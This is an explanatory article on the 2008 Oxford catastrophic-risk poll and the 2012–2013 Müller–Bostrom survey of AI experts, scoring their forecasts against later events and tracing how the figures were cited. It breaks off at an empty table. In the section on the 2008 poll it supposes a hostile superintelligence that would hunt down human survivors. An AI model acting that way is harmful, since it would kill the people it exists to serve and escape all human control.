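# The 2008 and 2012–2013 expert surveys on AI risk and timelines, scored against later evidence

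## What the two surveys were and how such forecasts can be scored

In 2008 and again in 2012–2013, researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed people for numerical forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) polled participants at a conference on large-scale disasters. The median (middle) answer gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of AI experts, whose median answer gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2040. Neither date has arrived, but both surveys asked other questions too, and some of the answers can already be checked against events.

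### The institute and its field

The institute studied existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hardly any academics worked on this in the early 2000s. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the first wave of such research to transhumanism, the view that people should use new technology to go beyond their biological limits. According to the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and one of its first researchers, Anders Sandberg, had both belonged to an online transhumanist community called the Extropians.

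Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. The first grant paid for a few people for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), an insider who concedes that his history is not unbiased, recalls three salaried researchers besides the director and much early work on the ethics of human enhancement. The 2008 conference was an attempt to build an academic community around global catastrophes, and AI was one of several topics. AI became a main subject of the institute's research only after 2009, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing grew into *Superintelligence* (2014).

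The two surveys come from different stages of the institute's work on AI. In 2008, AI was one item on a list of dangers. By 2012, the institute had hired technical AI safety researchers, and experts learned from the invitation to the later survey that Bostrom would use the results in the coming book.

The Future of Humanity Institute grew to about 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Ough found former staff who believed that the university meant to stifle their work, but also a former member who thought the institute had badly harmed itself by being uncooperative.

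### Why researchers asked for opinions

For some dangers, such as large asteroids striking the Earth, researchers can estimate a yearly probability from how often they have happened in the past. Statisticians call this a frequentist probability. Advanced AI had no such record in 2008, since nobody had built any, so forecasters had to use subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen, which that person should revise as evidence comes in. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources and found that 45% of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion.

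If each person is slightly more likely to judge correctly than not, and they judge independently, pooling their opinions tends to cancel individual errors, and the group's median should move towards the truth as the group grows. Independence is the doubtful condition, because people who fill in a form at the same conference have heard the same talks, and averaging does not remove a bias they all share. In other fields, researchers can give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues point out that this is hard to do here, because nobody has a track record on events without precedent.

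Some critics would reject the numbers altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts with the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. The choice of reference class hardly matters for a coin toss, and for car accidents two reasonable choices might give estimates that differ by a fifth. For geopolitical events, the choice is already unclear and ultimately depends on the analyst's intuition. This objection seems strong against a probability of AI-caused extinction. It has less force against a forecast of what machines will be able to do by a given year, because the forecast can be checked when that year arrives.

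Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to make well-founded predictions. The AI researcher Donald Michie had run a similar poll in the early 1970s, asking 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. He also asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, and about half of those who answered that question thought the risk was negligible.

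### What each survey asked

Sandberg and Bostrom circulated their questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. They asked respondents for a "best guess" at the chance of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, including wars, pandemics, nuclear terrorism, nanotechnology accidents and killings by superintelligent AI. For each kind, respondents gave separate probabilities for at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. Finally, they were asked for the overall risk of extinction.

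The poll had no question about when advanced AI would arrive, so its AI figures combine how likely respondents thought superintelligence was this century with how dangerous they thought it would be, and the two can't be separated. A respondent who put extinction by AI at 5% might have thought superintelligence almost certain and mostly safe, or unlikely and deadly.

The 2012–2013 survey took the beliefs separately. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and got 170 responses. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then asked four questions:

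- which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI
- by what year the respondent saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI would exist
- how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, there would be superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions
- how the long-run effect on humanity would turn out, with 100 percentage points to divide among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)"

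For the question about dates, respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For the questions about speed and outcome, they were asked to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Their answers are therefore conditional probabilities and cannot be compared directly with the 2008 figures.

Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying a median chance of arrival by a median chance of disaster can give a figure that differs a good deal from what the group believes. In an invented example, three people put the chance of superintelligence this century at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 90%, 10% and 10%. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. Multiplying each person's own two estimates gives 9%, 5% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

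The years in the date question are percentile dates. A respondent's 10% date is the year by which they think there is a 10% chance that HLMI will exist, and the 50% and 90% dates work the same way. A respondent whose 50% date is 2040 thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by 2040 as to arrive later or never, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2040.

The choice of average matters more than usual with such dates. For the 50% date, Müller and Bostrom report a median of 2040 but a mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) of 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could be thousands of years too late but only slightly too early. If nine people say 2040 and one says 3000, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2136. The median is therefore the better guide to a typical respondent, though it doesn't show how widely the answers varied.

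### Scoring a probability

A forecast resolves when events settle the question it answered. A yes-or-no forecast is then right or wrong, but a single outcome can't prove a 10% forecast right or wrong, because that forecast leaves both outcomes possible.

One way to judge probability forecasts is to check their calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts against the weather. The forecasts bore some relation to how often it rained, but Brier concluded that the forecaster needed to adjust the probability scale. Checking calibration requires a long series of forecasts, and a survey with one question about extinction by AI covers only one event.

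Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to hedge or play the system. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the version now in common use is

Brier score = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. For several forecasts, one takes the average. (Brier's original formula adds up the squares for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

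Because the score squares the error, forecasters can expect their best score when they announce the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces f. The forecaster's expected score is then p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on f, and the first is smallest when f equals p.

If an event does not happen, a forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. These are all good scores, because all three forecasts gave the event a low probability. The non-event had a 99% chance under the 1% forecast and a 90% chance under the 10% forecast, so it shifts the odds between those two by a factor of only 1.1. Separating them properly would take something like a hundred comparable cases, in which one forecaster would expect about one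 event and the other about ten, but there is only one twenty-first century to score.

If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Low forecasts of extinction will therefore look good whenever anyone scores them.

A score also has to be compared with a baseline. Brier's paper works through ten rain forecasts that score 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the real forecasts showed some skill. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence of this kind on forecasts of ten years or more and found very little. Most of the old exercises had no such baseline, forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and many of the predictions were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972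 and 1988 gave no measure of reliability.

The Oxford surveys do better than that on confidence, since they asked for numbers throughout. Their wording is mixed. Historians can roughly count a million deaths in a war, but "most human professions" is harder to judge. Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to specify whether they meant most of the professions on a list or the ones that most working people do. A machine that could do all office work but no plumbing might satisfy one reading but not the other.

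### What can be tested, and when

Some of the 2008 questions can resolve long before 2100, but only as "yes". For example, the question about a pandemic that kills a million people resolves "yes" in the year one happens, but can't resolve "no" until the end of the century. The disasters in the poll that have resolved by 2026 can therefore only be ones that occurred, and a tally of them is too biased a sample to measure the calibration of the whole list.

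The dates in the 2012–2013 survey can be checked in a different way. By December 2026, many respondents' 10% dates had passed. If HLMI had not arrived by such a date, the forecast would score 0.01, with the same weakness as the example above, and if it had arrived, the respondent would have to count that as a surprise. It can be more informative to ask how far machines had progressed by then and whether they were on course for the later dates, but this test is indirect and depends on a judgement about which achievements count as progress towards "most human professions".

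The older estimates can also be tested indirectly against those of later forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, while questions that resolve quickly may have little to do with them. They suggest scoring forecasters instead on early-warning indicators, which are short-range events with some link to the distant one, and on how well they predict the judgements of other accurate forecasters. Neither the 2008 poll nor the 2012–2013 survey was designed this way, but a reader can adapt the idea by checking whether people with ten more years of evidence give different estimates, and in which direction. If they do, the older estimates look mistaken when judged by the newer ones. The newer group may also be wrong, and it usually consists of different people answering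 a differently worded question. Karger and colleagues treat agreement among forecasters as an imperfect stand-in for accuracy.

The remaining forecasts are still unresolved. The median dates for a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI are 2040 and 2075, and the 2008 extinction forecasts run to 2100. The superintelligence question has no calendar date because its periods of 2 and 30 years begin only when HLMI exists. The question about good and bad outcomes covers "the long run", so only an existential catastrophe, one of its five possible answers, could settle it.

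## The 2008 Oxford conference poll and the parts of it that have resolved

Sandberg and Bostrom published the results of the 2008 poll in a five-page report with one table of medians, about a page of comments and a set of small charts. One of the table's eight rows is about AI. Two others, on natural pandemics and on wars, cover disasters that have since killed more than a million people.

### Who answered, and what they said

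The conference ran from a Thursday evening to a Sunday afternoon. According to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a post by IEET, a think tank to which Bostrom belonged, the organisers wanted to bring together contributors to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays Bostrom had just co-edited. Delegates from many disciplines came to hear them.

Not all the speakers were alarmed. *TEOTWAWKI!*, a preview in Reason by the journalist Ronald Bailey (the institute paid for his travel), mentions a biosecurity researcher who apparently planned to argue that a man-made plague was becoming less likely. Another speaker was going to compare modern doomsaying with older superstitions. Only one talk was mainly about AI, so most attendees were probably laypeople on that subject, even if they knew a lot about other risks.

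The report doesn't state how many people answered, what share of the participants they made up, or what their professions were. The number matters because one person who changes their mind can shift the median of nine answers, but will hardly move the median of ninety. These are the medians for disasters before 2100:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
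|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

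Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and mention two biases in particular. Unpacking bias leads people to give a higher total probability when a question lists the ways something could happen. The availability heuristic leads them to judge an event likely because examples come to mind easily, as they probably would during a conference about disasters.

They also left blank answers out of the medians, although they thought some blanks might have meant "zero". For example, if six people put the risk from AI at 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and four others left the question blank, the median of the six answers would be 5%. If the four blanks meant zero, the median of all ten would be 3%. Nobody can make this correction for the real poll without knowing how many people skipped each question.

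Respondents could also use the form to advise policymakers. Some wanted no funding at all for AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human thinking. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the technology would end up in the right hands and people would understand its risks.

### Whether the numbers fit together

The eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, a little under the 19% for extinction from any cause. The row for wars overlaps with the row for nuclear wars, and without the nuclear row the sum is about 16.6%. An engineered virus released by an army might also belong in two rows. The remaining gap could reflect dangers the form left out. Respondents suggested quite a few, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids, physics experiments and contamination brought back by space probes.

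That reading relies on adding medians, which doesn't generally give the median of the total. Suppose three people each see a 15% risk of extinction, but each attributes all of it to a different cause. The median for every cause is then zero, while the median for the total is 15%. The closeness of 17.6% and 19% is mildly reassuring, since a sum of 60% would have suggested careless answers. But it is weak evidence of how much risk respondents saw outside the list.

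AI has the second-lowest median of the eight risks for a million deaths, below even nuclear terrorism, but is tied for the highest for extinction. It is also the only risk with the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. For natural pandemics, the billion-death median is a hundred times the extinction median.

The obvious interpretation is that respondents thought an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everybody. A pandemic can run out of people to infect, and a war can end with survivors on both sides, but a hostile superintelligence might keep looking for survivors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made this case in the talk on AI, arguing, according to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, that there would be no final battle, nowhere to hide and no second attempt: "Failure kills you immediately." The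 speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, by contrast, accepted that neither was likely to wipe out humanity, and the poll's extinction medians for those two are low. Yudkowsky's talk may not have influenced the answers, though, because it was on the last morning and the report doesn't include when people filled in the form.

Equal medians can't prove that respondents held this view. In the following invented group of five, both medians are 5%:

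| Respondent | AI kills at least 1 billion | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1% |
| B | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 10% |
| E | 40% | 10% |

Only C thinks a billion deaths would mean extinction. The other four give humanity at least an even chance of surviving such a disaster. The real answers may have looked like this, or everyone may have answered 5% to both questions. The report's charts plot individual answers as grey dots, which shows their spread but not which dots belong to the same person. The two medians may also come from different sets of people, since anyone could leave either question blank.

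### Pandemics and wars since 2008

The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the biggest natural pandemic before 2100 would kill at least a million people. COVID-19 had killed more than a million people within a year. Countries have reported about seven million deaths, and the real toll is higher because many people died without a test or a proper record. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on the duties of states to prevent biological catastrophes, cites a World Health Organization estimate of around fifteen million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021, which is still only 1.5% of a billion.

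Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus reached people from animals or through a laboratory accident in Wuhan. If it came from animals, the 60% forecast for a natural pandemic gets a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If researchers had altered the virus before it escaped, the event belongs in the row for engineered pandemics, where the 30% forecast scores 0.49. An unaltered virus that leaked from a laboratory would not clearly belong in either row.

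Read literally, the natural pandemic question may have resolved without COVID-19. AIDS was killing more than a million people a year in 2008, so deaths from it would have passed the threshold soon after the conference. Respondents who answered 60% were presumably thinking of a new pandemic.

Even so, 60% looks low. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people or more, so there were three in the ninety years before the poll. If such pandemics occur at random at the same average rate, about 3.07 would be expected in the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−3.07), or roughly 95%. A forecast of 95% would have scored 0.0025, better than the median respondent's score. This baseline is crude, since medicine has improved while travel has increased.

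The forecast about wars is easier to score. Respondents gave a 98% chance that all wars before 2100 would together kill at least a million people. The yearly counts of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that records deaths in armed conflict, add up to well over a million since 2008, with Syria, Ethiopia, Ukraine and Afghanistan among the worst cases. Counting deaths from hunger or disease caused by the fighting would raise the total further. The forecast scores 0.0004, which is nearly perfect, but anyone who expected the 21st century to resemble the previous two would have given much the same answer. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses a record of 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, or about one new war every two years.

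According to Reason, Gary Ackerman, an expert on terrorism, cited an estimate at the conference of a 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. No such attack had occurred by the end of that period in 2018. The estimate was one person's and not part of the poll. The poll's own question about nuclear terrorism set a much higher threshold, a million deaths, and stays open until 2100.

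None of this helps much in judging the AI row. Someone who answered 100% to every question would have a perfect score on natural pandemics and wars. Respondents had centuries of wars and epidemics to draw on, but no such record for AI. Their low figure for pandemics might suggest that they underrated dangers in general, but it might equally mean that they paid little attention to historical frequencies, which wouldn't have helped them with AI. Whether eighteen years without an AI catastrophe count against the 5% depends on when respondents expected the danger to arise.

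### How later writers used the figures

The 19% figure stayed in use longer than a result from a five-page report on an informal poll normally would. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue", and cited the poll in a note. He called the respondents "mainly academic experts on various global catastrophic risks", a detail missing from the original report, and added that their views did not necessarily represent those of the wider expert community. In the main text, he also conceded that such estimates are subjective and that the most reasonable figure might be much higher or lower, but he left out the original report's warning about blank answers.

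For comparison, Bostrom's note cites the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year, or 9.5% over a century. This number is weaker support than it looks, because the review used it to decide how much weight to give future costs and benefits. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential-risk estimates, left it out on the grounds that nobody had meant it as an estimate.

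Aird's database includes the poll. Its entry for the 19% has a "subjective quality weighting" of 10, compared with 1 for entries by individual authors such as the philosopher Toby Ord and 3 for the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus median in July 2019 was a 1% chance that no humans would be alive in 2100. A weighting of 10 is high for a poll with an unknown number of respondents. Aird warns that the estimates are probably not independent, because many of the people who made them knew each other or had seen each other's numbers.

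Aird also thought that Beard and colleagues were wrong to state, in an appendix, that respondents had no time frame for the separate risks. The original report supports Aird, since it says that participants estimated the chance of each disaster before 2100.

Some of the caution was lost as the figure spread. In 2021, Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* still included the "grain of salt" caveat, but it described the poll as a survey "of experts at a conference", whereas Sandberg and Bostrom had referred only to participants.

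Biosecurity researchers used the poll's pandemic estimates. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* compares them with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 0.01% for a natural pandemic and 3% for an engineered one. The poll's estimates are close to these, at 0.05% and 2%, although Ord counted any permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the poll as the first of three ways to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They liked that it asked directly about that risk, but called the answers "likely highly subjective and unreliable" because Sandberg and Bostrom had not corrected for who chose to respond and nobody had trained the respondents to give well-calibrated probabilities.

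Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other two methods give far lower estimates. The poll's 2% for an engineered pandemic, spread evenly over 92 years, is about 0.022% a year. One alternative extrapolates from past deaths in terrorism and war to attacks that kill more than five billion people, and assumes that one in ten of those attacks would lead to extinction. It gives about 0.00019% a year, roughly a hundredth of the poll's figure. The other starts from accidents and misuse in research on dangerous viruses and gives at most 0.00008% a year, but it relies on a guess, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, that one in 10,000 pandemics that began this way would be an existential catastrophe. They regard both methods as conservative because past data don't capture the main reason for worry, that future technology could make advanced biological weapons much easier to build.

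## The 2012–2013 survey of four expert groups

The published results of the 2008 poll leave out how many people answered it. For the 2012–2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom described the four groups they had approached, reported how many replies came from each, and printed the questionnaire and an invitation letter.

### Who they asked

In November 2012, Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 88 participants in "Philosophy and Theory of AI", a conference Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most of the participants were theorists who did little technical work, and many were sceptical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. One keynote speaker, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, had been criticising such claims since the 1960s.

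The second group was the 111 people at two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one on its impacts and risks. AGI means a machine with broad abilities like a person's, rather than one that does a single task well. The vast majority did technical work, and they thought AI research should return to its original aim of general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, who had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other, announced the survey there and sent it out about ten days later.

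In April 2013, the survey went to members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. In May, it went to the hundred most-cited living AI authors on Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine for research papers. This last group was older and more senior than the average academic, and many of them worked in the United States.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
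|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% |

In three of the four groups, each person got an email with a unique link to a one-page online form. Those who hadn't answered got a reminder ten days later and another ten days after that. Müller and Bostrom could not get the addresses of the Greek association's members, so they sent everything to its mailing list, which may partly explain why so few replied. The letter to the most-cited authors urged them to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

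The response rates also reflect how well people knew the organisers. Everyone in the first two groups had attended an event that Müller or Bostrom helped to run, and those groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers. The AGI conference attendees supplied 72, so the pooled results lean towards their views.

Slightly fewer than 170 people gave those answers, because several belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom wrote to these people only once but counted their answers in each group.

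Of the 170 answers about home discipline, 107 were computer science, 20 were philosophy, and 14 were psychology or cognitive science. On a scale from 0 (none) to 9 (expert), respondents rated their technical expertise in AI at 6.26 on average and their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85.

### What counted as high-level machine intelligence

The form opened by defining HLMI as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The definition refers only to what a machine can do, because researchers disagree about what intelligence is and whether it can be measured on a single scale. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because they expected the existing ones to distort the answers. The phrase "human-level intelligence" tended to provoke resistance. Terms like "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" were already associated with particular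 camps, and people outside those camps might have ignored a survey that used them.

AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary page by a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, cites Bostrom as replacing the neutral name with "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials.

Respondents still had to guess what parts of the definition meant. "Most" was vague, as Müller and Bostrom later regretted, and so was "typical human". One expert complained of not knowing what a typical human was, but agreed to answer. A typical human can't perform surgery or fly an airliner, so on a literal reading the standard for those professions would be close to zero. Respondents presumably compared the machine with a typical surgeon or pilot. The definition also omits cost, so a machine that did most jobs at a thousand times the price of human workers would qualify.

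Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine meeting their definition would very likely pass a classic Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human in written conversation. They did not claim that a machine passing the test would meet their definition.

After reading the definition of HLMI, respondents first answered a question about which research methods might contribute most to it. The question was included partly to make them think about what building such a machine would involve before they named a year.

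### The dates

These are the median answers from each group, with the mean for the 50% date in the last column:

| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Mean 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Most-cited authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
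| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The AGI researchers expected HLMI about ten years earlier than the other groups did, which is unsurprising given that many of them were trying to build it. Respondents from the philosophy conference gave almost the same 50% date as the most-cited authors, which is more surprising given the conference's reputation for scepticism. Its firmest sceptics may not have answered the survey; Dreyfus, for one, refused to.

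The pooled 50% date matches the AGI group's and is eight to ten years earlier than the dates for the other three groups. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom give the date as "around 2040-2050", which describes the four groups better than the pooled date does.

The groups disagreed more about when HLMI would be 90% likely. The Greek researchers had both the earliest 10% date and the latest 90% date, 73 years apart. The gap was 43 years for the AGI group and 46 for the most-cited authors. But only 26 Greek researchers answered, so a few people could have moved their medians a long way.

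The pooled mean for the 50% date is 41 years later than the median because some people gave very late dates. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their mean, was 153 years. A single answer of 5000, the latest year on the form, would have raised it to at least 230, so nobody can have chosen that year, and a number of people must have given dates some centuries away.

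Respondents could also tick "never" instead of giving a year. Two did so for the 10% date, seven (4.1%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date. Ticking "never" for the 90% date means thinking that the chance of HLMI will never reach 90%, not that HLMI is impossible. If the answers were consistent, 21 of those 28 people thought HLMI would eventually become at least 50% likely, but never 90% likely.

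Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both the medians and the means. Leaving them out of the means makes sense, because "never" can't be averaged with a year. But a median only requires putting the answers in order, so they could have ranked "never" last.

Counting the "never" answers would hardly matter for the 50% date. The median would move from the 82nd of 163 dates to between the 85th and 86th. For the 90% date, it would move from between the 71st and 72nd of 142 dates to between the 85th and 86th. The published median of 2075 for the 90% date is therefore probably too early as a summary of everyone's views.

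Working out the corrected date would require the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the anonymised data online, but the results page on the website of the PT-AI conference series now contains only a reference to their published chapter.

The AI Impacts summary of the survey gives the wrong dates for the most-cited authors. It lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, where the chapter has 2024, 2050 and 2070. The wrong dates are identical to the pooled ones, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. They also appear in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* and in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book. The error puts the group's 50% date ten years too early. The summary also gives the philosophy conference's response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who answered.

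### Good and bad outcomes

Müller and Bostrom report the answers about HLMI's long-run impact on humanity as means, not medians:

| Impact on humanity | All | Philosophy of AI conference | AGI conferences | Greek AI association | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
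| On balance bad | 13% | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |

(Weighting the four groups' figures for "extremely bad" by their numbers of answers gives 17%, not 18%. Müller and Bostrom don't explain the difference, but a few people may have skipped the question.)

The often-repeated claim that experts saw a one in three chance of a bad outcome comes from the pooled answers. Müller and Bostrom added the 13% for "on balance bad" to the 18% for "extremely bad" and rounded the total of 31% to "about one in three" in the abstract. More than a third of that total is for outcomes that respondents considered only "on balance bad", though the figure is sometimes taken for the chance of a catastrophe. The same respondents put 52% on the two good outcomes.

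The addition itself is legitimate, because means, unlike medians, always add up to the mean of the total.

A few high answers can raise a mean a lot. Suppose eight people put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and two put it at 70%. The mean is then 18%, like the survey's, but the median is 5%. The survey's mean therefore doesn't show that a typical respondent saw an 18% chance of catastrophe, or that experts had become more worried since 2008, when the median for extinction by AI was 5%. The 2008 figure also covered only extinction and did not assume that advanced AI would arrive.

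The groups behind the pooled figure differed widely. Bad outcomes of both kinds add up to 35% for the philosophy conference and 36% for the AGI conferences, but only 19% for the Greek researchers and 21% for the most-cited authors. For catastrophe alone, the AGI group's mean was three times that of the most-cited authors. But the AGI group also put more on "extremely good" than the most-cited authors, who gave "on balance good" 40%, by far the largest number in the table.

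Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of the AGI conferences, where the vast majority of participants did technical work. Another explanation is that people who travel to conferences about general intelligence or the philosophy of AI take extreme outcomes more seriously than other researchers do, whether their work is theoretical or technical.

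The question asked only about HLMI, a machine about as capable as a typical human worker, yet Müller and Bostrom discuss the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". Their abstract also gives the one-in-three figure directly after a sentence about superintelligence. Many respondents probably did have superintelligence in mind, since the previous question was about it and the median answer gave a 75% chance that it would follow within 30 years of HLMI. But someone who thought it would never follow could have been thinking of effects such as unemployment.

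### Earlier polls

Müller and Bostrom compared their results with four earlier polls and kept some of the wording similar so that readers could compare them too. The oldest is the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists that Michie reported, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that it isn't clear Michie ran it. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the answers as percentages, but these add up to only 62, so they are more likely numbers of people.

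*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) uses another publication of the same poll, in which 27% of respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The pollsters do not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were.

The next poll took place at a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the workshop there that gave the field its name. Many prominent researchers attended, including all the surviving members of the workshop, and the audience answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom.

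In the Dartmouth vote, 41% of 123 voters said it would take more than 50 years for machines to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said it would never happen. In the 2012–2013 survey, only 4.1% chose "never" for the 50% date. But the Dartmouth question set a much higher standard. Someone who thinks machines will never fall in love could answer "never" to it and still expect them to do most jobs. The same audience was more hopeful about understanding the brain. Of the 110 people who voted on that question, 46% thought that within 50 years scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

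*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes them as experts who were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. The participants gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The last two dates are strikingly close, since most people who can hold a conversation never do research of that quality. The experts strongly disagreed about the order in which AI would reach such milestones.

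The closest forerunner is *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), an informal poll at a conference in January 2011. It had 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The 90% date is 75 years later than in the 2012–2013 survey. Part of the difference might come from the 2011 definition, which required a machine that could replace humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity. That definition was easier to satisfy in one respect, because it didn't require manual work.

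Sandberg and Bostrom offered respondents the same five kinds of outcome as the later survey did. Many respondents gave a lot of weight to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad", so the split did not come from disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

Their poll also included a question, settled within a month, on whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. The respondents, who said they had thought a great deal about AI, gave a median probability of 64.5%, and Watson won. That gives a Brier score of about 0.13, somewhat better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

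Müller and Bostrom warn that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever one asks. If so, a date of 2040 would reveal more about a habit of forecasters than about AI. The polls give the claim only modest support:

| Poll | What machines would achieve | Middle answer | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
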